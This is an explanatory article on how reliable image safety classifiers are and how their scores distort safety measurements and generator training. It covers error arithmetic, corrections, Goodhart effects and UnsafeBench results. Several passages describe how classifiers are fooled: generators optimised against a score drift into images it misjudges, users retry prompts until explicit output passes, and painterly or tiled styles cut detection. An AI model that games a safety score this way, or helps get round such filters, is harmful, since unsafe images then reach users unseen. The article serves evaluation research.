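# How reliable automatic toxicity classifiers are for generated images, and how their scores shape image generators

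## What image safety classifiers are and where generators use them

A text-to-image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL·E or Midjourney, turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. These generators can produce pictures that their makers do not want to give anyone, including pornography, gore and hateful symbols. An image safety classifier is a separate program that takes a picture and returns a score or label for unsafe content. Researchers also use the terms "toxicity classifier" and "NSFW classifier". NSFW stands for "not safe for work", which mostly means nudity and sexual content but sometimes includes gore and violence.

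People can't check billions of pictures by hand, so developers use classifiers to choose which pictures to train a generator on and which of its outputs to show users. Researchers also use them to compare the safety of generators. All of these uses depend on the scores being right often enough. A better score may mean that a generator produces fewer harmful pictures, or only that it produces fewer pictures that the classifier flags.

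Stable Diffusion, which the company Stability AI released openly in 2022, is a diffusion model. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, describe how such a model works. Generation starts from random noise, something like the static on an old television. A neural network estimates the noise, the program subtracts a small part of that estimate, and the cycle repeats many times until a clean picture remains. The prompt steers every cycle. The network makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the program combines them:

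estimate used = estimate without prompt + s × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

The number s, usually between 0 and 20, sets how strongly the prompt influences the image. The safety classifier checks what the image shows, since this procedure does not.

### How each kind of classifier reaches its score

Most classifiers return a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an image counts as unsafe. The meaning of the score varies considerably between types of classifier.

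NudeNet, developed by notAI-tech, detects body parts in an image, draws a box around each and gives it a label and a score. The current release has 18 labels, which cover exposed and covered breasts, buttocks and genitalia, but also faces, feet, bellies and armpits. In the developer's sample output, one image yields an exposed belly with a score of 0.80 and a female face with a score of 0.79. Users must decide which labels and scores make an image unsafe, so "NudeNet rates" from two papers may count different things. In the supplement to *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski and colleagues report that they counted only exposed genitalia as inappropriate, not otherwise provocative images. *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025) counted an image as NSFW when the probability of an unsafe class exceeded 0.7.

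According to the notes for an older release of notAI-tech's *NudeNet*, the first detector was trained on 12,000 hand-labelled images and its successor on 160,000 images, all labelled by software. That release also included a separate classifier, which returns one probability for "safe" and one for "unsafe" without drawing boxes. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of eight classifiers, tested this classifier and gave its training set as 160,000 images, but notAI-tech gives that number for the detector. The classifier has a different dataset, which the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* describes as more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. Among them, the charity found nearly 680 that it knows or suspects to be sexual abuse material or other harmful material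 of minors.

Most of the other classifiers start from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP turns an image or a piece of text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Training moves the embedding of each image closer to the embedding of its caption. A program measures how well an image and a phrase match by taking the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which rises towards 1 as the embeddings point in more similar directions.

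The simplest way to build a classifier on CLIP is to put a small network on top of it. LAION, the group behind some of the largest open collections of images with captions, did this for its own data. LAION's *CLIP based NSFW Detector* (2022) takes an image's embedding, the 768 numbers that one version of CLIP computes for it, and returns a value from 0 (safe) to 1 (NSFW). According to *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), the group collected training images by searching an earlier LAION collection for pictures whose CLIP embeddings lay close to keywords for five classes, then adding drawings from an art site and an anime site. This gave about 682,000 images, of which 369,507 were labelled "neutral" and 207,969 "porn", with the rest under "drawing", "hentai" and "sexy". People checked the test set but not all of the training labels. The detector targets pornographic and sexualised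 content, so a low score is no evidence that an image is free of violence, such as a beheading. Because CLIP both helped choose the examples and supplies the features, the training set could also lack kinds of sexual image that CLIP places far from the keywords, and the detector could then have trouble recognising them.

Q16 covers a much wider range of content. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, named it after question 16 of a questionnaire for dataset publishers, which concerns material that might be "offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". Q16 compares an image's CLIP embedding with two text embeddings, one for inappropriate content and one for its opposite, and assigns the image to the closer one. To get these two embeddings, the researchers began with sentences of the form "This image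 is about something negative". They then adjusted the numbers in the embeddings directly, leaving CLIP unchanged, until the pair separated a set of labelled images as well as it could, so the final prompts can't be written out in words.

Q16's labels came from the Socio-Moral Image Database, in which 2,716 people rated 2,941 images on a moral scale. Schramowski and colleagues used the 962 images with a mean rating below 2.5 as inappropriate examples and the 712 with a mean above 3.5 as counterexamples. With the best version of CLIP, Q16 classified images it had not trained on with 96.3% accuracy, and 60 labelled examples were enough to pass 90%. These high accuracies apply to easy cases, because the selection left out the more than 1,200 images between the two cut-offs, on which raters were lukewarm or split.

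Q16 flags a broad range of images. Even after Schramowski and colleagues retuned it for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with a stricter cut-off of 1.5, it flagged 40,501 of about 1.3 million images. Gas masks, guillotines and revolvers topped the list, which also included ticks and spiders. Flagging this broadly is reasonable for prompting a human to take a second look. Schramowski and colleagues built Q16 for documenting datasets and advised against removing particular images based on its output. Within a year, Schramowski and other colleagues were using it to grade image generators.

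Stable Diffusion includes a safety checker that compares each finished image with a fixed list of concepts. The developers had not documented the procedure, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked it out from the source code in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. The checker stores the CLIP text embeddings of 17 phrases, each with its own similarity threshold. If the image's similarity to any phrase exceeds that phrase's threshold, the user gets a black image. The checker also stores embeddings for three "special care" concepts. If an image is close to one of these, the checker becomes stricter by lowering all 17 thresholds.

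The code contains only the embeddings, not the phrases. Rando and colleagues ran lists of likely words through CLIP to find matches, and recovered 15 of the 17 phrases exactly and the other two nearly exactly. All 17 concern sex or nudity, and the three special-care concepts are depictions of children. Neither list covers violence or gore. Qu and colleagues count 20 concepts, which combines the 17 concept embeddings and 3 special-care embeddings defined in the copy of the code at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The two lists have different functions, since a match with a special-care concept changes the thresholds but does not itself block the picture.

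CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* lists CLIP as the parent model and has "More information needed" under both training data and testing data. People seem to have set the thresholds by judgment. Boykis (2022), in a blog post about the code, calls the tuning very manual and quotes the programmers' remark that a stronger filter is more likely to block benign images.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a written instruction and returns text. Asking it whether the image is unsafe turns it into a safety classifier. Qu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4V and two open models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, this way, using three prompts for every image. The first asked the model to classify the image as safe or unsafe, the second added definitions of unsafe content, and the third also told the model to forget its own definition and use the one supplied. Because the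 replies were often long sentences, the researchers trained a smaller language model to sort them into safe, unsafe and uncertain.

These VLMs were trained on general image and instruction data, and developers write the safety policy in the prompt. This makes the policy's scope easy to change, but two teams that word the prompt differently effectively have different classifiers, even if they use the same model. Developers can also train a VLM further on safety labels. For *LlavaGuard* (2024), researchers labeled 3,200 images by hand under nine categories, including sexual content, animal cruelty and disasters, and fine-tuned LLaVA on them.

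With a hosted moderation service, a developer sends content to a company and gets scores back. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* introduced the present model in September 2024. OpenAI based it on GPT-4o, its general model at the time, and calibrated the scores to reflect how likely the content is to belong to each category. At launch, the model accepted images for six categories: two for violence, three for self-harm and one for sexual content. The hate and harassment categories covered only text, as did sexual content involving minors, for which the OpenAI API reference still lists only text. According to OpenAI's current guide, approved organisations can use a separate image classifier for child abuse material. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* describes training data that mixes de-identified real content, expert annotation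 and synthetic examples. Its accuracy table covers only text, so it doesn't show how accurate the model is on images.

The LAION detector, Q16 and the Stable Diffusion checker all start from CLIP embeddings, and LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder. Agreement between two of these tools is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people who looked at the image separately. NudeNet, Q16 and the LAION detector were trained on images that no generator made. Qu and colleagues list only one of the conventional classifiers they compare, MultiHeaded, as trained on generated images. It adds five small classifiers to CLIP, for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political content, and its training set had 800 images.

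### One picture, four uses

Suppose a web crawler finds a nineteenth-century-style oil painting of a bare-breasted woman bathing in a river, and the LAION detector gives it a score of 0.6.

The first use of a classifier is to filter training data, and whether the painting is removed depends on the threshold. NVIDIA's *NSFW Filter*, part of the company's software for preparing datasets, runs the LAION detector and by default removes every image that scores above 0.5, including the painting. NVIDIA advises users to review a sample of scores and calibrate the threshold. *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* used 0.7 for a similar CLIP classifier, and NVIDIA's filter would keep the painting at that threshold.

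A developer can also tag images and let others decide which to exclude. Schuhmann and colleagues filtered for illegal content in LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, but otherwise kept potentially offensive images and published a detector's NSFW scores with the collection. The detector marked 3% of the images as NSFW. Stable Diffusion's developers then trained on the English part of the collection without excluding the images tagged as NSFW.

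Stable Diffusion's output reflected the nudity in its training data. Schramowski and colleagues looked up the 100 training images closest to the phrase "japanese body" and found explicit nudity in 90% of them, against an average of 22% across 50 countries. When they prompted Stable Diffusion with the same phrase, NudeNet found nudity in over 75% of the results, against an average of 35%. These results show a need for filtering, but not how much a given filter would have helped, since nobody trained the same generator on filtered data.

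Now suppose the generator has learned from other nudes and produces a similar bathing scene while its developers are still adjusting it. In reward training, a classifier scores each new picture, and the training procedure changes the generator to make pictures with better scores more likely. The procedure may use the scores directly, without a threshold. A score of 0.6 is then worse than 0.5 and much worse than 0.1, and training favours any change that lowers the score. That change might be added clothing, or it might be a shift in colour or texture that leaves the woman as she was.

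After release, developers use the classifier to decide whether to block an output. When a user's prompt produces the bathing scene again, the Stable Diffusion checker compares the picture with its 17 concepts. If the picture is too similar to any of them, the user sees a black square. A developer using OpenAI's service would get a score under "sexual" and could choose to show the picture, hide it or send it to a human reviewer.

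Lastly, researchers use classifiers to check whether the adjusted generator is safer than the original. They usually run both on the same prompts and count the flagged pictures. Schramowski and colleagues made ten images for each prompt in their own test set, I2P, and counted a picture as inappropriate if Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. Their NudeNet rule covered only exposed genitalia, so the bathing scene would count as inappropriate only if Q16 flagged it. If the rule also covered exposed breasts, the same NudeNet output could be enough to count the picture as inappropriate.

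Schramowski and colleagues chose not to use Stable Diffusion's own checker to evaluate generated images, because it flagged too many harmless pictures for their purpose. They still thought it suitable for warning users and holding back doubtful images. Both opinions make sense, because the harm from a false flag depends on how the checker is used. When it blocks a harmless picture, one user loses that picture, but when it is used to compare two generators, false flags can hide a real difference between them or create a false one. False flags in training data filtering remove a subject from what the generator can learn, and in a reward they can repeatedly push the generator in the wrong direction.

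Researchers also adopt classifiers that earlier papers used. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection found more than 250 academic works that cited or used the NudeNet dataset or used a classifier trained on it. It examined 50 of these works, and 29 relied on the NudeNet classifier or model.

### Counting the errors

Researchers evaluate a classifier by comparing its flags with labels from people. The invented counts below describe 1,000 pictures, 100 of which people labeled unsafe.

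| | People say unsafe | People say safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Classifier does not flag | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 45 safe pictures that the classifier flags are false positives, and the false positive rate is their share of all safe pictures, which is 45 of 900, or 5%. The 20 unsafe pictures that it misses are false negatives, and the false negative rate is their share of all unsafe pictures, which is 20 of 100, or 20%. Recall is the share of unsafe pictures that the classifier flags, here 80%. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that are unsafe, here 80 of 125, or 64%. A low false positive rate doesn't guarantee high precision. In this table, the classifier flags only 5% of safe pictures, but more than a third of its flags are wrong because there are nine times as many safe pictures as unsafe ones.

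The F1 score combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / 1.44 ≈ 0.71

Accuracy, the share of all pictures on which the classifier and the people agree, is 935 in 1,000, or 93.5%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that never flagged anything would reach 90% on these pictures while finding no unsafe content.

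All these figures depend on the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 can only remove flags, so false positives fall or stay level and false negatives rise or stay level. A single accuracy figure does not show how a classifier balances the two errors. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) repeats the LAION detector developers' own result, an accuracy of 0.961 on 3,000 hand-labelled samples, and their recommended threshold of 0.5, but the two error rates cannot be calculated from that accuracy alone.

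Schuhmann and colleagues report that an earlier LAION classifier, which ran on an image network other than CLIP, caught 96.45% of NSFW test images and wrongly flagged 7.96% of safe ones. Those figures don't describe the detector that LAION later used for its tags.

Kappa corrects agreement for chance. In the table, people call 10% of the pictures unsafe and the classifier flags 12.5%. If the two had nothing to do with each other, they would still both say "unsafe" for 1.25% of pictures and both say "safe" for 78.75%, which makes 80% agreement by luck. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the classifier covers:

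kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.935 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.675

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The program that never flags anything has a kappa of 0, even though it is 90% accurate.

Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to agreement among more than two people. For the three annotators who labelled the images in *UnsafeBench*, it was 0.47, which Qu and colleagues describe as moderate. The annotators settled disputes by majority vote, so a classifier's label counts as an error if it matches the outvoted annotator's.

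## How classifier errors change a measured safety rate

Researchers who compare generators usually have no human label for each picture. They have only the share of pictures that a classifier flagged. This measured unsafe rate combines the unsafe pictures that the classifier caught with the safe ones that it flagged by mistake. If the true rate is the share of pictures that people would call unsafe, then:

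measured unsafe rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Epidemiologists use this formula for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. The table below uses a hypothetical classifier with a recall of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.05.

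| True rate | Unsafe and flagged | Safe and flagged | Measured rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 2% | 1.7% | 4.9% | 6.6% | 26% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 4.5% | 13.0% | 65% |
| 40% | 34.0% | 3.0% | 37.0% | 92% |

If a classifier wrongly flags 5% of safe pictures and misses 15% of unsafe ones, a perfectly safe generator will have a measured unsafe rate of 5%. At a true rate of 2%, the measured rate is more than three times the true rate, and only about a quarter of the flags are right. At 40%, the measured rate is slightly too low because missed unsafe pictures outnumber wrongly flagged safe ones. According to Lee and colleagues, the two errors cancel when the true rate equals the false positive rate divided by the sum of the two error rates, which here is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.15), or 25%.

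Under this formula, measured differences between generators are also smaller than the true ones. Each percentage point of change in the true rate moves the measured rate by only 0.8 points (recall minus the false positive rate). Halving a true rate of 40% lowers the measured rate from 37% to 21%, which still looks like a large improvement, but halving a true rate of 2% lowers it only from 6.6% to 5.8%. With 1,000 pictures from each generator, chance alone typically shifts the difference between two rates this low by about 1.1 points, so the comparison could easily miss the improvement, and the safest generators are the hardest to rank.

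Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, tested this kind of distortion on generated images, although they measured the share of men and women rather than safety. They had people label about 9,000 images from each of two face generators and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion, then compared the labels with classifiers' counts. A classifier with about 97% accuracy misstated one gender's share by 4.98% of its true value. Earlier papers had reported fairness improvements of 2.35%, 0.75% and 0.32%, all smaller than that error.

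### Correcting the measured rate

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for screening tests, which solves the formula for the true rate:

estimated true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

For the 6.6% in the table, the correction gives (0.066 − 0.05) / 0.80 = 0.02, which is the true rate. The correction fails if recall equals the false positive rate, because the classifier then flags safe and unsafe pictures equally often. If the two are close, dividing by their small difference magnifies small errors. With a recall of 0.50 and a false positive rate of 0.30, an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes an error of five points in the estimate.

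Researchers also have to estimate the two error rates from pictures that people have labelled. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, show how much uncertainty estimating these rates can add, using HIV tests as an example. In an East African survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. Correcting for test errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. About four fifths of the variance comes from the false positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 people known to be HIV-negative.

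A safety team would have the same trouble with a small labelled set. If people label 100 pictures as safe and the classifier flags five of them, the estimated false positive rate is 5%, with a standard error of about 2.2 points. That error alone makes the corrected rate uncertain by about 2.7 points, more than the 2% the team is trying to measure.

More labels would reduce this uncertainty, but the correction would still assume that the classifier makes errors at the same rates on the labelled pictures as on the pictures under test. Suppose a team borrows the 5% false positive rate from a paper about photographs, but the rate on its own generator's pictures is 8%. If the generator produces no unsafe pictures, the classifier will still flag 8% of its pictures, and the correction will give an unsafe rate of (0.08 − 0.05) / 0.80, or 3.75%, instead of zero.

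Error rates measured on one set of pictures can be wrong for another, even if the classifier's error rate for each kind of picture stays the same. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of safe landscapes and 20% of safe swimwear pictures. Its false positive rate is 4.8% on a labelled set that is four-fifths landscapes and one-fifth swimwear, but 10.5% on generated pictures split equally between the two. Prompts chosen to elicit unsafe content may well produce many borderline pictures, so a false positive rate measured on ordinary photographs is a poor estimate of the rate on those pictures.

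Correcting for classifier errors can produce an impossible negative rate. Here, a measured rate of 4% would give a corrected rate of −1.25%. Either the sample was unrepresentative by chance or the assumed error rates are wrong for these images, and a team that rounds the result up to zero hides the problem.

Labeling only one generator's flagged pictures and applying the share of correct flags to another generator works badly when their true rates differ. In the table, 92% of the same classifier's flags are right at a true rate of 40%, but only 26% are right at a true rate of 2%. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) compares the assumptions behind such methods, using a classifier for toxic comments. Estimated changes between datasets become smaller if a given score is assumed to always mean the same chance of toxicity, and larger if score patterns are assumed to stay the same within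 toxic and non-toxic comments. Rogan and Gladen's correction makes the second kind of assumption. Wu and Resnick found that a wrong assumption causes less error when the classifier is more accurate.

The correction works well when its assumption holds. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, with 1,000 test answers and 200 labelled ones, the usual 95% confidence interval around the raw score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. Teo and colleagues had success even with rates measured on different images. They estimated CLIP's accuracy at recognising gender on celebrity portraits, then used it to correct counts for Stable Diffusion's faces. For one prompt, the error fell from 9.14% to 0.05%. However, both sets of images were faces, so they were much more alike than, for example, holiday photographs and generated gore.

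### Unequal errors between generators

A comparison of two generators can still be valid with a biased classifier if the bias is the same for both. The comparison is much less reliable when a safety method changes how the pictures look, because the bias may then differ between them.

Suppose a method leaves the content of every picture alone and only makes the pictures more painterly. The classifier learned from photographs, so its recall drops from 0.85 to 0.60, while its false positive rate stays at 0.05. The true unsafe rate is 10% throughout:

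before: 0.85 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 13.0%

after: 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 10.5%

A paper could report a 19% reduction in unsafe pictures when the method has prevented none. Correcting both measured rates with the original error rates gives 10% and 6.9%, which increases the apparent reduction to 31%. The second rate returns to 10% only when the correction uses a new estimate of recall on the painterly pictures.

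Classifier errors can also make a safer generator look worse. If a method halves the true rate of unsafe images from 10% to 5% but replaces nudes with bare-shouldered portraits, it might raise the classifier's false positive rate from 5% to 12%. The measured rate then rises from 13% to 15.7%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar reversal in real data, where one language model judged two others. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The judge's raw verdicts showed Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points. Both confidence intervals excluded zero. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers. It accepted right answers only 9 percentage points more often than wrong ones,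 compared with 38 points for Qwen's.

Using separate error rates brought the estimate to −0.2 points, but the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8, so it was useless for choosing between the models. Fiedler had more success with a method called PPI++, which starts from the human labels for each model and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = human rate in labelled sample + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate in labelled sample)

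When the judge is poor, λ is small, so the estimate relies mostly on human judgments. The estimate correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 14.9 points.

These were right-or-wrong answers to exam questions, so the numbers don't measure the size of the problem for images. The same arithmetic applies, though, so anyone comparing two image generators needs human labels on a sample from each. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates separately for each model, with confidence intervals.

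### What changes when the score becomes a target

So far the classifier has only measured pictures that a generator would have made anyway. Once someone uses the scores to choose or change the pictures, the classifier's error rate is no longer fixed, because doing so favours unsafe pictures that the classifier wrongly scores as safe.

A simple output filter can make the measured unsafe rate misleading. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 pictures, 100 of them unsafe, and a filter deletes everything that a hypothetical classifier flags. The filter removes 85 unsafe pictures and 45 safe ones, leaving 870 pictures, of which 15 are unsafe. This cuts the true unsafe rate from 10% to 1.7%. But if the same classifier then grades the remaining pictures, the measured rate is zero, and so is its recall, because the 15 unsafe pictures left are the ones it missed. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score,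 Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the general point that choosing among finished outputs is a form of optimisation, even though the model stays the same.

Training can also make previously rare pictures common. The resulting problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people rely on them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

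Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the score. If a developer generates 50 beach scenes and keeps the one with the lowest NSFW score, that scene is probably tamer than average, but the lighting or crop probably also lowered its score by chance, so it is less tame than its score suggests. If the real differences and the noise are independent, normally distributed and have equal variance, half of the expected improvement in the score is real. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. In this simple case it is fairly harmless, because pictures with better scores are still safer on average.

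In extremal Goodhart, optimising a generator for a classifier's score leads it to produce images unlike those on which the score was reliable. In ordinary photographs, less visible skin may be a good sign of less nudity. But a generator in training might produce naked figures with blue, marbled skin, which are rare in the classifier's training data and which the classifier scores as safe. Harder optimisation makes such unfamiliar images more likely, and a test on ordinary photographs would not reveal the problem.

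Causal Goodhart can occur with ordinary pictures. If many pornographic photographs in a training set were taken in bedrooms, a classifier may learn to give an image a higher score if it contains a bed. This association is real, and it is useful as long as nobody acts on it. But if a developer rewards a generator for low scores, the generator may learn to put the same naked figures in a kitchen. That would lower the scores without making the pictures safer, because the beds weren't what made them unsafe.

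Adversarial Goodhart involves someone else with their own goals. A user who wants pornography and knows which classifier the service uses can try prompts until an explicit picture gets past it. A company selling a generator could test several versions on its customer's classifier and submit the one with the best score. The classifier's error rate on a random sample understates how often it will be wrong in these cases, because people are searching for its mistakes. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the four effects often occur together, and more than one of them could explain the painterly pictures.

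### The over-optimisation curve

The best-known measurement of this effect comes from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how true quality changes as a model is optimised for a higher score. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, which scores answers, instead of people and called its score "gold". It labelled 100,000 comparisons between answers. They trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, then optimised language models for the smaller models' scores.

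The gold score first rose and then fell, while the score under optimisation kept climbing. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with two short formulas, in which d measures how far the optimised model has moved from the original (the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions):

choosing the best of n answers: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

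reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

α sets the early gains, and β sets how quickly they turn into losses. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α / (2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using results from up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. A penalty for moving away from the original model, a common safeguard, had only the same effect as stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings. They attribute the fall in gold scores mainly to extremal Goodhart, since simple noise would have slowed the gains without reversing them.

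*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, showed that the amount of preference data limits the achievable gain, however hard one optimises. In their simplified formula, this limit grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. They too used a large reward model in place of people.

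Optimising against a flawed score does not always lead to a downturn. Wahi gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every output. An NSFW classifier with that flaw would flag too many pictures at a fixed threshold, but it would still rank them correctly and so work well as a reward. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that too much optimisation can be either useless or harmful, depending on how common very large errors are. For image safety, the dangerous case would be a classifier that scores some extremely explicit pictures near zero, if the generator can learn to produce them.

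This reasoning doesn't show how large the effect is in real image generators, and experiments with other image rewards have had mixed results. *GARDO* (2025) describes a generator that scored higher on a reward for legible text while its pictures got worse, and *NormGuard* (2026) lists over-sharpening and unnatural lighting among the side effects of training on scores for human preference. But in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026), models optimised for any one of three image scores also improved on the other two, though by less than on the score they were optimised for. None of these rewards was a safety classifier. For a generator trained on an NSFW score, the size of the gap depends on the classifier's recall on pictures the generator makes after training, and tests on earlier pictures can't measure that.

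## Tests of classifiers against human labels

The error rates needed for the corrections above come from tests against human labels. These rates depend on the images tested and on the definition of "unsafe" that the labellers followed, and both vary a great deal between tests.

### UnsafeBench

Qu and colleagues based UnsafeBench on 11 categories of unsafe content from a policy OpenAI published for DALL·E in 2022. They turned the policy into 158 search phrases and ran them on two collections: LAION-5B, which contains images from the web, and Lexica, a public gallery of generated images, mostly from Stable Diffusion. The searches returned 12,932 images. The researchers labelled these themselves and set aside 2,786 that they could not call safe or unsafe, such as blurry ones. Of the remaining 10,146, they labelled 4,048 unsafe.

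They then ran eight classifiers on the images. Five were conventional tools (Q16, MultiHeaded, NudeNet, the LAION detector and the Stable Diffusion checker) and three were VLMs (GPT-4V, LLaVA and InstructBLIP). All eight date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are out of date for current products. The scores still matter when reading the many papers that used these tools to grade generators.

The table gives F1 scores for Q16 and GPT-4V, and the average F1 score of all the classifiers that Qu and colleagues considered able to detect each category. The last column gives the F1 score that would result from flagging every image.

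| Category | Share unsafe | Q16 | GPT-4V | Average | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 16% | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Harassment | 22% | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Self-harm | 19% | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Violence | 42% | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Sexual | 65% | – | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Shocking | 52% | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Illegal activity | 52% | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
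| Deception | 35% | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Political | 59% | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Health | 36% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Spam | 40% | – | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.57 |

GPT-4V had the highest score overall (0.709) and in most categories. Averaged over the classifiers, scores were highest for sexual and shocking images and lowest for hate and spam.

The last column complicates that ranking. A program that flags everything has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of unsafe images, so its F1 is high when most images are unsafe. On sexual images, only GPT-4V scored higher than such a program. The Stable Diffusion checker scored 0.785 and NudeNet 0.624. Those lower scores don't make the classifiers worthless, since nobody would use a filter that blocks every picture, but F1 is a poor guide to their quality on a set like this one.

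In the hate category, Q16 missed 30.6% of the hateful images and flagged 16.6% of the safe ones, which gave it an F1 of 0.533. With the same error rates on a set that was 65% unsafe, a higher share than in the hate set, its F1 would be about 0.78, almost level with the Stable Diffusion checker's on sexual images. Part of the difference in F1 between categories therefore comes from the share of unsafe images in the search results.

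The rates of missed unsafe images and wrongly flagged safe ones are more useful than F1 for choosing a classifier. On the hate images, GPT-4V missed only 14.4% of the unsafe ones, less than half as many as Q16, but it flagged 42.5% of the safe ones. Fewer than three in ten of its flags were correct. A company mainly concerned with blocking hateful images might accept that. Q16 is better for comparing two generators, because under GPT-4V even a generator that made only safe images of this kind would have a measured hate rate of 42.5%.

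Both classifiers missed some well-known symbols, including tattooed swastikas and the "Happy Merchant", an antisemitic caricature. Qu and colleagues count 58 hateful images that both classified as safe. That count is hard to reconcile with the classifiers' error rates, since 14.4% of the 160 hateful images is only about 23.

Many researchers count an image as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet flags it, as Schramowski and colleagues did with I2P. Qu and colleagues report that this combination has an F1 of 0.665 across the categories the two tools cover, and they conclude that it needs to improve.

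### Web pictures, generated pictures and paintings

Several classifiers were worse at detecting sexual content in generated images than in images from the web. The F1 score of the Stable Diffusion checker, which is used to screen generated images, fell from 0.833 on web images to 0.727 on generated ones. The LAION detector's score fell from 0.783 to 0.678, and NudeNet's from 0.650 to 0.596.

The share of unsafe images also fell, from 69% to 61%, which can lower F1 even if a classifier's error rates stay the same. Even under the assumptions most favourable to the checker, this accounts for only about half of the drop in F1.

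In other categories, the share of unsafe images differed much more between web pictures and generated ones. For political images, it rose from 41% on web pictures to 76% on generated ones, and GPT-4V's F1 rose from 0.605 to 0.909. For deception, the unsafe share fell from 50% to 18%, and F1 fell from 0.827 to 0.422. Because these shares changed so much, neither change in F1 is good evidence that GPT-4V handles generated images better or worse than web pictures.

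MultiHeaded's developers trained it on generated images. Its F1 on sexual content was higher for generated images (0.815) than for web images (0.692), even though a smaller share of the generated images was unsafe. This fits Qu and colleagues' preferred explanation, that classifiers do best on the kind of image they were trained on.

The researchers grouped the other classifiers' mistakes by similarity to look for their causes. Two kinds of generated image stood out: those showing nudity or violence in an artistic style, and those made up of several small pictures in a grid. The researchers then ran an experiment on both kinds.

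Researchers started with 40 realistic unsafe pictures from the web. NudeNet and the LAION detector had correctly classified the 20 sexual pictures, and Q16 the 20 violent ones. The researchers used Stable Diffusion to repaint each picture "in the style of oil painting" at six strengths, and also made versions of each as grids of 4, 9 and 16 tiles. After they removed pictures whose content had changed in the repainting, 17 originals and 153 variations remained. The classifiers generally became less accurate as the painterly style grew stronger and as the grids grew larger.

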